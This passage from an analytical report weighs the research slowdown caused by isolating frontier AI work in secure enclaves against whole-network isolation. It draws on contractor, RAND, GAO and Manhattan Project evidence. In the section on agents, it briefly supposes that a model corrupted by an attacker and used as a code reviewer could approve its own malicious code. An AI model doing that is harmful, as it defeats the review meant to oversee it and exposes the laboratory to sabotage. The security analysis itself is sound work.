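This makes distance less of a problem because the sites exchange weights once per phase instead of at every step. If a phase lasted several days, couriers could carry the weights. However, the prototype protects the data and lets the weights travel, while an enclave must protect the weights. The laboratories' executives had to sign a memorandum before their staff could share weights. The published account gives neither the model's size nor a comparison with training at one site, so it is evidence that the method runs, but not that a frontier model trained this way would be as good.

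### When agents do the research

AI agents could make an enclave much easier to work in, because the developer can run its own model there. The model can answer questions that people would otherwise search for, and can check code before it goes for signing. The developer would still have to host or replace every outside product its engineers use, and each one needs servers, maintenance and perhaps a special agreement with the supplier.

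Agents can also propose more code than people can review. If they propose 1,000 changes a day for use in the enclave and one engineer can properly review 20, the company needs 50 reviewers. It could have a model do some of the reviewing, but a model that an attacker had corrupted might approve its own malicious code.

The larger problem is that researchers outside the enclave may depend on the best model, whose weights are inside. If the output cap is too tight for heavy use, they have to use a weaker model. Suppose the best model makes a researcher 1.5 times as productive as she would be without AI, and the weaker one 1.3 times. Switching to the weaker model reduces her output by 13 per cent. With 85 per cent of research time spent outside the enclave, that adds 11 points to the boundary cost and cuts the saving in the first example from 19 points to 8.

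The loss grows as AI takes over more of the work. If the best model made people ten times as productive and the weaker one seven times, tiering would be 6 points slower than whole-network isolation. This assumes that an isolated network would let everyone use the best model freely. The SL5 draft would not quite allow that, because it also caps what leaves its enclaves. Still, a laboratory approaching automated research has the weakest case for tiering on speed, unless its model's answers can cross the boundary as fast as people and agents need them. The SL5 draft suggests sending out only plans, which weaker models would carry out. This would work best where coming up with an experiment is harder than running it.

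### Evidence from classified work

The closest thing to a measured value for *s* comes from a contractor, Booz Allen. *Multi-Class Operations to Power Intelligence Missions* describes how the firm moves parts of classified software projects to unclassified settings. On one programme, it chose developers whose tasks were quick and easy to separate from the rest and moved them to remote work. Their productivity rose by 20 per cent, which implies that they had been producing about 17 per cent less inside. Using that figure for *s*, with 15 per cent of time inside and a 2 per cent boundary cost, tiering would save about 12 percentage points.

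That number deserves little weight. Booz Allen doesn't explain how it measured productivity, it sells this kind of service, and it chose the developers most likely to benefit. It also attributes the gain to people finding better working rhythms at home, which is unrelated to signed code or egress limits. The same programme had earlier brought in staff who had not yet received clearance, which saved money and widened the pool of developers but didn't make anyone more productive.

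The firm's warnings may be more useful than its percentage. It found that a badly chosen split can create more rework than it saves, and that the method requires sending out clear tasks and getting back discrete products. On another programme, staff translated secret needs into unclassified requirements so that outside developers could build the software without knowing its purpose. An AI company could commission evaluation tools in the same way, but early-stage research would be harder to divide into separate tasks.

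For the RAND report *Moving to the Unclassified*, Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on telework, examined seven federal agencies that already worked outside government facilities, and interviewed staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images. They concluded that intelligence agencies could benefit from moving some unclassified functions out of SCIFs, though the right functions to move differ by agency.

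Weinbaum and colleagues did not promise savings. Agencies might spend less on clearances and keep more of their staff, but they would have to buy remote access, collaboration tools and ways of transferring files between systems. The researchers therefore thought agencies might base the decision on their mission and on keeping operations running rather than on cost. They also wanted written guides telling employees which information belongs where. An AI laboratory would need such guides too, and writing them is part of *c*.

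The study supports the claim that organisations can separate some work from their secrets. It is weaker evidence of how much an AI laboratory would lose, because intelligence agencies start with nearly everyone inside and move suitable tasks out. A laboratory would be moving people in, and many of them chose an employer without SCIFs. *Reimagining the SCIF Life*, from the contractors' association INSA, argues more optimistically that the pandemic proved some work can succeed outside SCIFs and that this trend should grow. But the pandemic also forced agencies to postpone or drop whatever they couldn't do at home, so it is a poor test of how much work could stay outside permanently.

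GAO found that the US Defense Department had never formally evaluated telework against its goals. Officials told the auditors that telework had maintained or improved productivity, but had reduced collaboration and hurt the morale and retention of staff who weren't eligible. An enclave would create a similar divide between researchers who can work from home and those who must go to the secure room. Better government figures may not arrive soon, because in 2025 the federal personnel office cancelled guidance that had told agencies to assess the effects of remote work, according to GAO.

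Practitioners in scientific computing generally believe that security reduces productivity. NIST's *An Action Plan for High Performance Computing Security* (2016) calls this trade-off a rule of thumb and adds that academic supercomputers essentially can't be air-gapped because their users are scattered across many countries. The plan is an unfinished working draft and contains no measurements. A frontier laboratory employs its users and can decide where they work, so the problem of scattered users applies mainly to its outside collaborators.

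The leaders of the Manhattan Project disagreed about how strictly to compartmentalize research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, insisted that his scientists be able to discuss problems across divisions, and he held regular meetings where they did.

The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that secrecy had slowed the young soldiers he supervised, who were doing calculations on business machines without knowing why. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, nine times the rate. This is one man's recollection, and his team had also found a way to run several problems at once, so the explanation doesn't account for all of the speedup.

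This is also evidence about compartments rather than isolation, since the soldiers were behind the same fence throughout. If their experience is any guide, a laboratory that builds a secure room should tell the people inside what they are working on and worry at least as much about internal secrecy as about the missing internet connection. That applies to both designs, since whole-network isolation needs compartments too.

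### Why the experts could agree on the cost and still disagree

RAND's experts agreed that strict security had drawbacks but disagreed over whether its benefits justified them. When coding the discussions, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used SCIFs and ending remote work as examples of high-effort measures.

Two people could agree on how much isolation slows research and still disagree about whether it is worthwhile. If isolation slowed research by 25 per cent, for example, 12 months of work would take 16. If a theft would erase a 12-month lead, losing those four months would be worthwhile only if isolation cut the chance of that theft over the period by at least 33 percentage points. Someone who thinks a foreign agency is likely to succeed against an open network and likely to fail against a closed one would accept the delay, but someone who expects the agency to recruit an employee anyway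 would not.

If researchers spent 15 per cent of their time inside the enclave, tiering would stretch the same research by about three weeks, so it would need to cut the chance of theft by only 6 points to be worthwhile. This holds only if the enclave contains what a thief would take. If the developer's lead consists of training techniques that everyone working outside the enclave knows, tiering would delay research little but be nearly useless. The calculation counts only the developer's own lead. A government worried about what a thief might do with a dangerous model could reasonably accept a much larger slowdown than the company would.

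The panel lacked the expertise to estimate the slowdown well, because it had only one expert in AI research, alongside four in security engineering and four in security leadership. Its members could judge how spies work far better than how waiting for every small change would affect a training team. Their agreement that the slowdown would be large is credible, but it doesn't establish whether research would slow by 10 per cent or 50.

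### Would a competing laboratory accept it?

Sceptics doubt that any laboratory in a race would isolate itself voluntarily. A company that loses a quarter of its output may fall behind a rival that accepts the security risk, and its researchers can leave for that rival. Security specialists are also familiar with managers who reject a measure that would work, adopt a much weaker one, and describe the two as equivalent. For example, managers could easily call a locked server room an "enclave" even if its firewall had a few exceptions.

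The objection is strong against one company isolating its whole network alone, but weaker against tiering, where the loss in the first example is 6 points instead of 25. Laboratories have already accepted some delay for security. OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks in 2026, though a short pause after a public incident is very different from a permanent slowdown.

Researchers would be more likely to accept isolation if their company started early. Before it faces an emergency, the company can let people work from home for now, try a secure office nearer to where they live, and negotiate with software suppliers. If it waits until the threat is urgent, it will probably ban home working, because its security staff will have no time to find anything better. Isolation would still put the company at a competitive disadvantage unless rivals adopted similar rules or a government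 required or paid for them.

Secrecy may also reduce outside scrutiny. A laboratory that treats its methods as state secrets can use that as an excuse to publish less about its models' dangers, and outsiders can't tell whether a withheld document would have helped a spy or embarrassed the company. Some proposed measures would make withholding information easier, such as the company review of employees' publications and the rules for their use of social media that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at ISL4.

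Defenders of isolation reply that a company can hide how it trains a model and still publish what the model does in safety tests. The same RAND framework calls for protected whistleblower channels from ISL2 upwards. The reply is more convincing for tiering than for whole-network isolation, because most staff and documents stay outside the enclave and the company has to justify what it puts inside. But the company would still choose whether to publish. The reply would be stronger if the company committed in advance to publishing particular results and let outside auditors into the enclave to check them.
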